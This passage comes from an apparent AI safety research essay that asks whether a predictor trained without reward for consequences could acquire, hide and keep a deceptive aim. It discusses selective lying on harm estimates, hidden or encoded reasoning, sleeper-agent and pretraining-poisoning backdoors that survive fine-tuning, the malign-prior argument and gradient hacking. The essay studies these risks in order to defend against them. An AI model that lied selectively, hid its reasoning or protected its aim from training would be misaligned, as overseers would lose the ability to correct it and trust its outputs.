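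The limits on a single forward pass matter less for a guardrail lie than for an elaborate scheme. To choose "an", a model must anticipate a later word and adjust the present one to fit. Lowering a harm estimate because the action would help a favoured agent might take only a few more steps.

### Rules that stand in for planning

A predictor also doesn't have to work out a new plan for each question. A chess player who has seen many knight forks can recognise a good one by its shape without calculating what follows. Similarly, a predictor could follow a rule such as "lower the harm estimate when the action gives this agent more access". Following the rule could achieve much of what a plan would in two or three steps.

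Such rules can determine the answer even in a network that can look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles on which Leela's learned preferences override its look-ahead. Finding planning machinery in a network therefore doesn't show that planning determines its answers, and those answers might serve an outcome even if the network has too few layers to plan.

An obvious objection is that something must have selected the rule. A chess player learns which forks are worth playing by seeing which ones win games. Training on prediction gives no such feedback about which false answers advance a goal, and a single forward pass is too short to invent many rules and compare their effects. The rule therefore only moves the planning to an earlier stage, and whether training could supply a suitable rule is a separate question.

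I find the rejoinder strong against elaborate rules and much weaker against crude ones.

A rule that always favours one kind of agent could arise by accident and might still do harm if that agent were dangerous. But a fixed rule would not adapt to new circumstances. If high estimates of harm began to help the agent, a predictor following the rule would keep giving low ones, whereas a predictor that judged consequences would switch. To handle new situations, the rule would have to depend on something more general, such as whether an action increases the agent's influence, and the network would again have to work that out during the forward pass.

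### Written steps

The Explainer gives the Scientist AI predictor more time to reason. Bengio and colleagues liken a direct answer to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and the Explainer's chains of statements to his System 2, which is slower and verbal. If a chain has ten statements and the predictor uses a 100-layer pass to judge each one given the previous ones, the reasoning can run through 1,000 layers in sequence. But after every 100 layers, the result has to pass through a statement that people can read. Because the predictor keeps no memory between queries, it can't privately store an unfinished plan.

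The extra steps could therefore help a deviating predictor plan, but it would have to put part of the plan into words or restart its hidden reasoning at every statement.

Readable text may not faithfully record a model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat text as a break in the hidden chain only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, later training has not turned the words into a code for something else, and developers do not adjust the text by passing gradients back through it, as they do with a network's internal activity. Even then, ordinary training can make written reasoning hard to follow without changing the measured depth, and a system with low opaque depth could still hide information in its choice of words.

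The network could also learn to do some of the written reasoning within a direct answer. Xu and colleagues taught their small transformer to trace graphs in writing, then gradually removed the written steps. It then solved six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass, twice the length it had learned to solve unaided. The Scientist AI objective trains direct and averaged answers toward the same posterior, so the network might similarly learn to do in one pass the reasoning the Explainer used to write out. Designers could require written statements for every important harm question, but this would slow answers and would not remove what the network had learned to do without writing it out.

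### Designs that allow more hidden steps

All these limits depend on the network's design, and some newer designs relax them. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing an output. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal activity back in as input where an ordinary model would write a word. Such a model with 100 layers could run through 5,000 layers in 50 of these steps without writing anything readable.

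Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a passage of text and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's maximum opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can. The larger figure assumes 48 rounds, though the model normally uses 12 to 16.

Outsiders often can't check the depth of commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, for unclear reasons. They also note that some reports describe the model as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

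Bengio and colleagues set requirements for how to train their predictor, but the argument from limited depth also depends on limiting how many layers the predictor can run through before it writes something down. A version that loops through its layers or reasons in latent space could be trained in a consequence-invariant way and still have far more time for hidden planning.

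## How many extra bits a goal adds to a model that already knows the world

A network with enough parameters and layers for a hidden aim may still be unlikely to acquire one if the aim would make the network much more complicated. The prior in the Scientist AI design favours short descriptions, and many researchers think ordinary training favours simple solutions too. How much this preference for simplicity protects against hidden aims depends on how many bits an aim adds to a predictor that already models the world.

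### The ten-bit penalty

Bengio and his co-authors argued in 2025 that a preference for short theories would favour honest ones. In their design, a theory of the world is a collection of causal mechanisms, each of which links a variable to a few direct causes. Giving such a theory a hidden agenda would mean adding instructions to the mechanisms. Each extra bit halves the theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits would cut it by a factor of 1,024. They expect elaborate agentic behaviour to take many more bits than that. The additions would probably also make the theory fit the data less well, which would lower its probability further. They say this threat needs more research.

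An accurate theory of the world has to include agents anyway, because people and companies have aims that affect what happens. The penalty for extra bits applies only to instructions that are not needed to explain the data.

The argument is about the theories that the predictor weighs. The network that answers questions is separate from these theories, and its weights could contain a goal that appears in none of them. To extend the argument to the network, we would have to assume that training favours networks with short descriptions, and we would need a way to measure the length of those descriptions.

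Length also depends on the language of the description. Any general programming language can imitate any other through a translator program, so changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount. Theorists often ignore this amount, but Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, is not sure when that is safe. A translator could easily take hundreds of bits, enough to outweigh a difference of ten. An agent would have a short description in a language with a built-in command for pursuing goals, but might take pages to describe in a language of physical mechanisms. Bengio and his co-authors accept that the choice of language is an important question.

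### Pointing at a goal the model already knows

The main reply to the ten-bit argument is that a capable model already contains most of the information needed to specify a goal. To predict text about honesty, money or a particular company, it has to represent those things. One of these representations could become a goal with the addition of what Hubinger calls a pointer, in effect a short instruction to pursue the thing represented.

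Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept and how many more it needs to point to that concept as its goal. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 percent of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them, each takes at most about a million parameters. But the model needs those concepts whatever its goal. If it had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit pointer could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that pointer would use one twenty-billionth of the network. Some pointers could be shorter. If the model kept its concepts in a numbered list, pointing to the 15th would take 4 bits and pointing to the 125,355th would take 17.

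As in the earlier count of 1,000-bit programs, the length of the pointer hardly affects how common goal-directed predictors are, because a longer pointer also allows more possible aims. How common they are depends instead on the length of the machinery that acts on the pointer, which nobody has measured.

In Hubinger's comparison the machinery adds no extra bits, because he assumes that every candidate model already has it. He argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that an honest model's objective gets longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, whereas a deceptive model can always use the shortest long-term goal. This advantage mostly disappears when the developers want only accurate predictions. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others consider minimising next-word prediction error about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is partly why Hubinger worries less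 about pretraining, although Carlsmith is puzzled that Hubinger thinks the prediction goal is much simpler than a goal of getting reward.

A deceptive model would also have to work out what training rewards and why scoring well serves its own goal. Hubinger argues that the weights need not store these conclusions, because the model can derive them each time from its knowledge of the world. This makes the model slower but doesn't lengthen its description. But a predictor that answers in a single forward pass has few sequential steps available for this, and any conclusion it can't derive within those steps must be stored in the weights, which adds bits.

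Designers could try to exploit this by favouring models that compute less. Hubinger doubts that such models would be competitive. In one set of translation experiments, the networks that were only just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. He describes the overall problem as some number of bits "underwater", which is how much training favours deceptive models over honest ones. He does not know whether the number is closer to 10, which combining several models might be enough to correct, or 10,000, which might require developers to redesign training from the ground up.

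### Whether a network has a slot for a goal

The pointer argument treats a network as a program with separate parts for knowledge, planning and the goal. Trained networks have no labelled place for a goal, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this picture. Even if a concept takes few parameters to represent, it might take many to pursue. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Pleasure may be the simpler concept, but it's not obvious that someone who understands both needs a more complicated mind to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

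Belrose and Pope go further. They think a goal is usually just a summary of behaviour, so a hidden aim would consist of many separate tendencies spread through the network. If there were 1,000 tendencies of 10 bits each, they would add 10,000 bits, and no short pointer could replace them.

This objection is stronger against general-purpose aims than crude ones. A predictor that lowers its harm estimate whenever a question mentions a certain agent needs only one connection between things it already represents, which may take few bits with or without a slot. To find new ways to help the agent as circumstances change, a predictor needs something much closer to the planner Hubinger describes.

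The objection also weakens the case that training would find the simplest possible goal. Carlsmith points out that, if it did, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest. He finds this hard to believe. Training may favour simple patterns partly because the facts a model has to learn tend to follow simple patterns. No corresponding fact determines which goal a model should have, so this explanation gives less reason to expect training to simplify goals.

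Experimenters could put an upper limit on the number of extra bits. They would teach a trained predictor a goal by changing as few of its weights as possible, then compress the list of changes. They could repeat this with a predictor that had never learned the relevant concepts. If the pointer argument is right, the first list should be much shorter. The result would replace guesses of 10 or 10,000 bits with a measured upper limit, though it would not show how often ordinary training produces such changes.

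### Description and evidence in one sum

Extra description and worse predictions reduce a hypothesis's probability in the same units, so they can go into one sum. Take a predictor with an aim and an honest twin that gives the same answers except where the aim leads to a false one. The expected lead of the honest twin, in bits, is

lead = ΔK + Σ Dᵢ / ln 2,

where ΔK is the number of extra bits needed to describe the aim, and Dᵢ is the expected excess loss, in nats, on the i-th false answer that someone scores. A lead of 10 bits means posterior odds of 1,024 to 1.

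In the running example, each lie adds 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits, to the loss. The table shows how many scored lies make the second term equal the first.

| Extra description, ΔK | Scored lies needed to match it | Scored questions, at one lie in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1.5 | 150 million |
| 50 bits | 8 | 770 million |
| 1,000 bits | 154 | 15 billion |
| 10,000 bits | 1,540 | 154 billion |

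Over 10 trillion scored answers, the lies add about 650,000 bits of loss, as calculated earlier, so it hardly matters whether describing the goal takes 10 bits or 10,000. A milder lie, such as reporting a 0.12 percent chance of harm instead of 1 percent, adds only 0.018 bits, so it would take about 560 such lies to match a ten-bit description.

If nobody scores the false answers, the second term is zero and the lead stays at ΔK however much data the learner sees. With ten extra bits, the honest twin would be 1,024 times as probable whether the learner had seen a million examples or a quadrillion. The length of a goal's description therefore matters most for questions that never appear in training or whose answers nobody observes.

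ΔK could also be negative, in which case the goal-directed predictor would start ahead. The table then gives the number of scored lies it takes for the honest twin to catch up, which it would never do if no lies were scored.

### Agents inside the simplest programs

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that ΔK might be negative for a predictor that considers every possible program and weights each by the same halving rule. Ray Solomonoff had proposed such a predictor decades earlier. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) presents this universal prior as completing the Bayesian framework, because the usual guidelines for choosing hypotheses and a prior can fail in complex situations.

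Suppose the predictor has to forecast what a certain camera will record. A straightforward program would need to contain the laws of physics, then pick out this one camera from everything else in the universe, which could take many bits. A very short program could instead specify some other simple universe and run it for a very long time. Life might evolve there, and a civilisation with its own aims might spread. These agents would add nothing to the program's length, because they would arise from running it without anybody having written them in.

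Such a civilisation might realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. It could then try to arrange events in its own universe so that the program's output matches what those people's cameras record. After a long run of correct predictions, it could produce a false one when an important decision depends on the prediction.

Christiano thought this would add few bits, about 10 if only one civilisation in 1,000 tried it. He suggested that such programs could have more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant prior weight, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. A direct description of the camera could easily take more bits than that. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes the same case using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few rules can produce very complicated patterns.

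The ten-bit argument doesn't apply to this case, because it assumes that someone adds an agent to an otherwise complete theory. This case is also a problem for the honest target itself, since Bengio and colleagues accept that a bad prior can make honest answers wrong. If the prior put most of its weight on programs that contain agents, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would also reproduce those agents' false answers.

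*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the civilisation could not know which events in its universe determine the program's output. The instructions for writing output are separate from the ones that run the universe, and nothing inside the universe depends on them. If there were 80 such instructions with three possibilities each, guessing the right combination out of 3^80 would take about 127 bits. Christiano replied that the straightforward program also needs bits to pick out one ordinary camera. A civilisation could send its message through many channels at once, such as enormous clumps of matter or the most energetic events in its universe, and the message would only have to be easier to read than the camera.

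*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another problem. No computer can calculate the universal prior, even in principle, so agents inside a computer program could not use it or simulate anyone else using it. At most, they could reason about approximations.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* retracts an earlier rejection of the argument and now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. Solomonoff's predictor does not expect to be a machine inside the world it predicts, so it treats its own position as a surprising coincidence and may accept strange explanations for it. But the argument requires another universe that is simple, produces intelligent life fairly quickly, and has plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they can never visit. The hypothesis also loses probability each time an important moment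 passes without interference. The post guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

A related worry does not depend on the universal prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a predictor that reasons about its own situation. Short simulations of such a predictor would take little compute, so it might conclude that it is probably in one, and that whoever runs the simulation will intervene after some pivotal decision. Its forecasts could then shift toward what the imagined simulators want. A 2025 proposal by Bengio and his co-authors offers a partial remedy: pose questions that leave out the AI itself, or stipulate that its answer has no effect on the world.

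Their strongest answer to Christiano is that a real predictor has limited computation for estimating how well each theory fits the data, whereas the universal prior doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. If a theory takes too much computation to work with, the predictor will estimate its fit poorly and give it less probability. A program that has to simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation before it can forecast tomorrow's rain would have no chance. This seems a good reason to set aside the literal version of Christiano's argument, and Carlsmith also gives little if any weight to arguments about unlimited searches over programs.

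A weaker version may still hold. One commenter on *Changing my mind* suggested limiting both the length and the running time of programs, which keeps the bound on total prediction error. Another replied that the time limit would also rule out a full simulation of our universe. The winning program might then itself be a learning algorithm, possibly with goals, and it could give its first false answer arbitrarily late. The bound would still limit its scored errors, but not its errors on hypothetical situations that never occur.

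For neural networks, the worry does not require a simulated universe. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that a network's preference for simple solutions might itself lead to deceptive alignment, because the network could learn a simple final goal and predict well only as a means to it. ΔK would be negative only if that goal and its machinery took less space than honest prediction.

### Complexity measured in weights

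A trained network is a setting of weights, and it has no program length that anyone can simply read off. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity in weights directly. It divides the possible settings into regions and gives each region a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability. For large amounts of data,

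F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. A difference of 10 nats makes one region about 22,000 times as probable as another.

The second term comes from counting weight settings. The share of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, the data can distinguish solutions whose average losses differ by more than about 1/n. Setting ε to 1/n gives a share of about n^−λ, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ ln n. In an ordinary statistical model where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters. It is usually much smaller in a neural network, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

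In this formula, nL corresponds to the evidence part of the earlier sum and λ ln n to the description part. One fully used parameter adds a half to λ, which after a trillion examples lengthens the description by 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits, about twice Bengio's ten bits.

A solution with slightly higher loss can be favored if it is simpler. Suppose solution A handles a rare exception correctly and solution B ignores it. B's average loss is 0.000000045 nats higher, the same increase as from the lies in the running example, but its λ is 10 lower.

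| Training examples | Cost of B's extra loss (nats) | B's saving in complexity (nats) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 45 | 207 | B, by 162 |
| 5 billion | 225 | 223 | About equal |
| 10 billion | 450 | 230 | A, by 220 |

After a billion examples, a Bayesian learner would overwhelmingly favour the solution that gets the exception wrong, but after ten billion it would overwhelmingly favour the correct one. A small but steady difference in loss eventually determines which solution it favours, because nL grows in proportion to the data while ln n hardly grows.

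A hidden aim would probably add complexity, in which case both terms count against it whenever its deviations are scored. But if the mechanism behind it stays inactive on every training input, its weights do not affect the training loss, so the data do not constrain them and λ need not rise. The only remaining penalty comes from the share of random weight settings that contain the mechanism. This penalty is the counterpart of ΔK, does not depend on n, and is missing from the formula. However, a mechanism that checks every question for an opportunity to lie is active during training and could raise λ even if no lies occurred there.

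*You Are What You Eat* (Lehalleur et al., 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, so testing alone cannot give strong assurance about how they will behave elsewhere. Developers shape a model mainly through its data, so the paper calls for alignment research to develop a mathematical account of how structure in the data becomes structure inside the network. If honest behaviour requires a complicated exception that the data rarely test, a learner may settle for a simpler solution without it, as the example with solutions A and B suggests.

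Researchers have begun to estimate λ for language models by sampling weights around a trained solution and measuring how quickly the loss rises. Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ through the training of a small two-layer model and found that it changed in stages as the model learned new abilities. Urdshals and colleagues (2025) found that estimates of λ for the open Pythia models were closely related to how far those models could be compressed. This supports treating λ as a kind of description length for a whole network. These results do not yet show how much a goal adds to λ, which would be a small difference between two large estimates. A natural next step would be to measure λ in matched networks with and without a planted goal, starting with networks small enough for the difference to be detectable.

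## Whether gradient descent removes machinery that does not help prediction

If a hidden aim formed early in training, later updates would have many chances to remove it. Each update changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the current batch, so if the machinery behind the aim makes a prediction worse, the gradient will push against it. Machinery that does nothing for prediction could also weaken through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless gradients from the data offset the shrinkage. Updates that improve other parts of the network may also overwrite the weights it uses.

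### Machinery that stays silent

Suppose a predictor has a recogniser, which detects questions worth lying about, and an output part, which lowers the harm estimate. A neuron between them outputs zero until the recogniser's signal passes a threshold. To calculate the gradient for a weight, the training software multiplies the sensitivities along each path from that weight to the loss. While the neuron is off, one of these sensitivities is zero, so the weights that serve only this mechanism have a gradient of zero. If the neuron stays off on every training input, gradients from the loss never change the mechanism, however much damage it could do later. Many current networks use smoother neurons that never switch off completely, which makes the gradient tiny instead of zero.

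Weight decay still acts on a silent mechanism. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, both ordinary values for language models, each step removes 0.003 percent of every weight. If no gradient restores a weight, it halves in about 23,000 steps. If the mechanism needs three such weights in sequence, its effect falls to an eighth in that time. A long training run should therefore erase most silent machinery that nothing else uses. But developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which also slows the decay, so an aim that formed late might survive.

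Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, calculate how reinforcement and decay balance. In their simplest model, a pattern's strength moves a fraction η of the way to its full value θ whenever the pattern comes up, and every step then removes a fraction d. If the pattern comes up in a share p of steps, its average strength settles at

w* = θ × (1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp).

With η at 0.1 and d at 0.00001, a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 steps settles at half strength. One that occurs once in 100 million steps settles at 0.01 percent, and one that never occurs decays to zero. The same rule applies to knowledge the network uses to predict accurately, so it could also lose the right answer to a very rare question.

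When patterns share parameters, only the directions that many patterns together keep rebuilding survive. If a hidden aim relied on the machinery the predictor uses to forecast plans, that machinery would survive because ordinary questions maintain it. Decay would remove only the connections that made the machinery serve the aim. Gao and colleagues tested their theory only in small artificial systems.

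Competition can also damage a silent mechanism. The recogniser relies on features that the rest of the network also uses. As training adjusts those features, the recogniser may start responding to the wrong questions or stop responding, and nothing in training would correct this.

### A small cost and a noisy gradient

Machinery that is active during training usually raises the loss slightly. By the earlier scaling-law estimate, diverting a million parameters from prediction in a trillion-parameter network adds about 0.00000001 nats per answer. If the loss on individual answers varies by about 2 nats, the average over a batch of 4 million answers varies by about 0.001 nats, which is 100,000 times that increase.

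That comparison exaggerates the problem. A gradient measures how the loss on one batch would change if the weights changed slightly, so most of the variation between batches cancels out. The remaining noise depends on how much the machinery's effect varies from answer to answer. Suppose removing the machinery would lower the loss by 0.00000001 nats on average, but would change the loss on individual answers by about 0.001 nats in either direction. The batch average then has a random error of 0.0000005 nats, 50 times the average reduction. Over many batches, the total reduction grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the total random error grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal after 10 billion answers, or 2,500 batches. If removing the machinery changed the loss on individual answers by 0.1 nats, this would take 100 trillion answers.

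Researchers describe this problem with the gradient noise scale, roughly the batch size at which a gradient's signal equals its random error. According to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024), the best step with batch size B and noise scale B_noise achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the improvement possible without noise. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) estimates the noise scale in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters by comparing gradients from batches of size 1 and 64, averaged over 4,096 batches. *OpenGNS* (2026) reports that the noise scale depends mainly on the loss a model has reached and hardly at all on the model's size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the usual simplified estimate can be orders of magnitude below the largest batch size that is still efficient.

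These measurements cover the whole gradient, which common errors dominate. The part of the gradient that acts against a hidden mechanism can have a much larger noise scale. In the example with the smaller variation, that noise scale is 10 billion answers, so a batch of 4 million would achieve only about 0.04 percent of the possible improvement in that direction.

Even when the pressure to remove a mechanism stands out from the noise, it can act too slowly to matter. Suppose the mechanism's strength is a single number that starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the mechanism is gone. At a learning rate of 0.1, a million steps of plain gradient descent would reduce it by only a thousandth. Most language models are trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0003, removing the mechanism would take about 170,000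 steps in the example with the smaller variation and 17 million in the other. Weight decay would usually be faster than either, unless ordinary prediction kept rebuilding the same weights.

Adam greatly speeds up removal if the mechanism is active only when the predictor lies. The predictor in the running example lies on one question in 100 million, or about once every 25 batches of 4 million. Weights that serve only this mechanism have no gradient between lies, so their typical gradient is small and Adam magnifies the rare nonzero ones. Each lie scored in training could move these weights by up to about 0.0015, which is five times the learning rate. A weight of 0.02 would then reach zero after about 13 lies, or a few hundred steps.

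If ordinary questions also used the lying mechanism's weights, their gradients would keep Adam's divisor large, and the gradient from each lie would change those weights much less. The hardest mechanism to remove would therefore have very few weights of its own, or would lie only on questions that training never scores.

### Training can replace a costlier solution

Small networks sometimes memorise their training answers, then learn the general rule much later, when their training loss is already close to zero. Researchers call this grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it mainly to weight decay. The networks minimise

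prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where α sets the strength of the decay and ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two circuits, or internal mechanisms, may give equally good answers, but one may need smaller weights to give them with the same confidence. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient. Strengthening it and weakening the other lowers the total even when the prediction loss has almost nothing left to gain.

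"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compares memorisation with learning a general rule in one-layer transformers that add two numbers and report the remainder after dividing by 113. The researchers trained networks on random answers to measure memorisation alone. To isolate the general rule, they used large training sets and checked that the rule produced over 95 percent of the network's output. They then compared the parameter norm each needed to reach the same confidence in the right answer. The norm for memorisation rose with the number of examples, while the norm for the general rule stayed the same. Above some critical number of examples, the general rule therefore needs a smaller norm than memorisation.

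Below that number, memorisation should be more efficient, even for a network that has already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by further training networks that had perfect test accuracy on a small subset of the same data. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero when the subset was below a critical size. As their theory predicted, that size did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

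This is good evidence that training can remove a solution that predicts well but is less efficient than another. It suggests that a deceptively aligned predictor is less likely to survive training if it reasons about how honesty serves its aim before every honest answer, because a circuit that skips this reasoning could give the same answers with smaller weights. But a selective deviator could already use the direct circuit for its honest answers. The pressure toward efficiency would then act only on its extra machinery, which might be very small.

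The same experiments show that gradient descent can be slow to replace a less efficient circuit with a more efficient one. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on training sets just above the critical size, where the two circuits were nearly equal in efficiency. At least six ended with the general rule only partly in place, including one with 83 percent test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised. Gradient descent could be similarly slow to remove a hidden aim that added little to the parameter norm, or could remove it only partly.

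Efficiency doesn't specifically favour honesty, either. Training on the small subsets destroyed a correct general rule because a worse solution was more efficient for the remaining examples. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay, and that realistic models have many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies.

### How long planted behaviour lasts

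Researchers have tested whether a behaviour persists by planting it in a model, then training the model on clean data. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and co-authors, who trained models to misbehave when a marker appeared in the prompt. The misbehaviour survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad answers and penalise them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising the marker, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it. Larger models kept the behaviour more often after reinforcement learning, the only method for which *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes.

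A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted a similar behaviour in five models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from only one of them. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it from all three larger models and mostly removed it from one smaller model. Only the other smaller model kept the behaviour under both kinds of training.

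The pirate training seems to have suppressed the behaviour without erasing it, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs with helpful answers, it disappeared and then returned during the same training. How quickly the behaviour disappeared depended heavily on the learning rate. In the larger models, pirate training suppressed it in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

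These experiments are a poor test of weight decay and overwriting. In most of them, the clean training froze the original weights and adjusted only a small set of added ones, so it could not erase anything. The researchers did retrain all the weights of the most persistent model, at a learning rate of 0.00003. At the weight decay they had used to plant the behaviour (0.01), decay alone would have taken about 2.3 million steps to halve a weight.

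Studies of pretraining are more relevant to a pure predictor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four kinds of behaviour while pretraining models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and three of the four measurably survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports similar persistence at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with a stronger effect in larger models, although a different way of planting the behaviour had a much weaker effect. The behaviour rarely appeared until fine-tuning had taught the models the format of a conversation. After pretraining, average benchmark scores were 58.5 percent for the affected 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3 percent for the clean one, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the planted behaviour.

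Continued pretraining on clean data weakens planted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a behaviour in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and then resumed ordinary pretraining. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had installed it, although every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, which is only about 2 percent of the model's full training run. They had too few versions to explain the difference.

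The speed at which a planted behaviour fades at first also doesn't reliably predict how fast it will fade later. *FOREVER* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model whose loss on old tasks rose about seven times faster at the start of training on new tasks than later. A long run might therefore leave more of a planted behaviour than its first few thousand steps suggest. It is not clear that a model forgets more slowly once it has trained for longer, since *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports broadly similar rates of forgetting for facts inserted after about 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

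### Whether a system could protect its aim

In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger suggested that a deceptively aligned system might influence its own updates by checking whether its objective still met some criterion and performing terribly if it did not. Because a gradient measures the effect of changing each parameter while the others stay fixed, any change to the objective would appear to raise the loss, so training would leave the objective alone. Hubinger accepts that training would probably remove the check if the system ever failed because of it, so the check has to work as a deterrent.

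The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) that gradient descent leaves a system almost no way to protect machinery that does not help prediction. It updates every connected weight at once, including those that implement any check meant to protect the machinery, so the system cannot shield any part of itself. Each update also depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a steep rise some distance away has no effect until training reaches it, and training would then remove whatever caused the rise. A system also cannot accept a higher loss now in return for a lower one later, because gradient descent does not credit a change for reducing the loss at later steps.

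In a simple model, a check that resists changes to the objective could work for a while, but training would gradually weaken it. Let x be how far the objective has moved, let g be the strength with which training pushes it, and let the check add a penalty of cx². The loss is then cx² − gx, and x settles at g/(2c). But the loss also has a slope of x² with respect to c, so training reduces c, and the check lasts for about 4c³/(3g²) units of training time. If c starts at 1 and g is 0.01, that is about 13,000 units, whereas without the check the objective would move by a full unit in 100. A check could therefore outlast training if the push were weak enough, but the objective would then need little protection. Weight decay would also weaken the check.

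Millidge lists exceptions in real training. Developers often cap the size of gradients, which could slow the removal of a mechanism with very large weights. Some regions of the loss are so flat that a mechanism could last for a whole training run. Some networks have parts that gradients don't reach. Developers could look for all of these, but he thinks it would be hard to detect a mechanism that made errors within a batch cancel each other's gradients.

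His argument covers only training in which a model's outputs do not affect its future data. Consequence-invariant training meets this condition within a single run, although a predictor could still indirectly influence a successor trained on records of the effects of its answers.

Attempts to build an example of gradient hacking have failed so far. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long discussion among researchers who tried to construct one by hand and found neither a working example nor a proof that none exists. A more recent post, *can models gradient hack sft elicitation*, looks at developers who train models to resist later changes. These developers have more control than a model has over its own training, because they can adjust the weights directly and simulate the attacks they want to resist, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. The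 post concludes that current models would struggle to protect themselves, at least when developers have the right answers to train on.

This makes active self-protection look unlikely in a predictor, but those several hundred steps directly targeted the protected behaviour. Ordinary prediction training would not target a lie on a question that never appears in training or whose answer nobody records. An aim that affected only such questions could persist without influencing any gradients.

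### The missing experiment

All the persistence studies began with a behaviour that training had rewarded until it was strong. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) notes that in earlier work of this kind, the behaviour was persistent by design. An aim that arose in pure prediction would never have had that reward, so it would have to form while decay and competition were already acting on it, unless it was a by-product of something useful. The planted behaviours also respond to markers that are absent from later training. A selective deviator, however, has to examine ordinary questions for opportunities, which gives gradients more to act on.

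Bengio and colleagues rely on the fact that training gives no signal about danger. But this also means that no such signal would remove a dangerous pattern once it had formed. Whether gradient descent removed the pattern would depend on how much it worsened prediction or how many weights it used.

The missing experiment would train an aim into a predictor, stop rewarding that aim, and continue ordinary pretraining for a very long time. The forum post *Has there been any work on the scaling laws of out-of-distribution capability/behavior decay?* asks for a similar test of whether a deliberately trained behaviour could survive another trillion tokens of broad, harmless training, and whether the result depends on model size.

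The experimenters would need several versions of the aim. One would stay inactive throughout the later training, another would check every question but never make the model lie, and others would make it lie on one scored question in 10,000, in a million or in 100 million. Training each version with and without weight decay would separate the effect of decay from the other pressures. The experimenters should also clear the optimiser's running averages when the reward stops, because *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* found that these averages can hold an influence that has no visible effect until later updates apply it.

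If the behaviour disappeared, the experimenters would still have to check whether its machinery had gone too. They could train the model to pursue the same aim again and compare how many steps it needed with how many a model that had never had the aim needed. Much faster relearning would suggest that the first model had kept part of the machinery.

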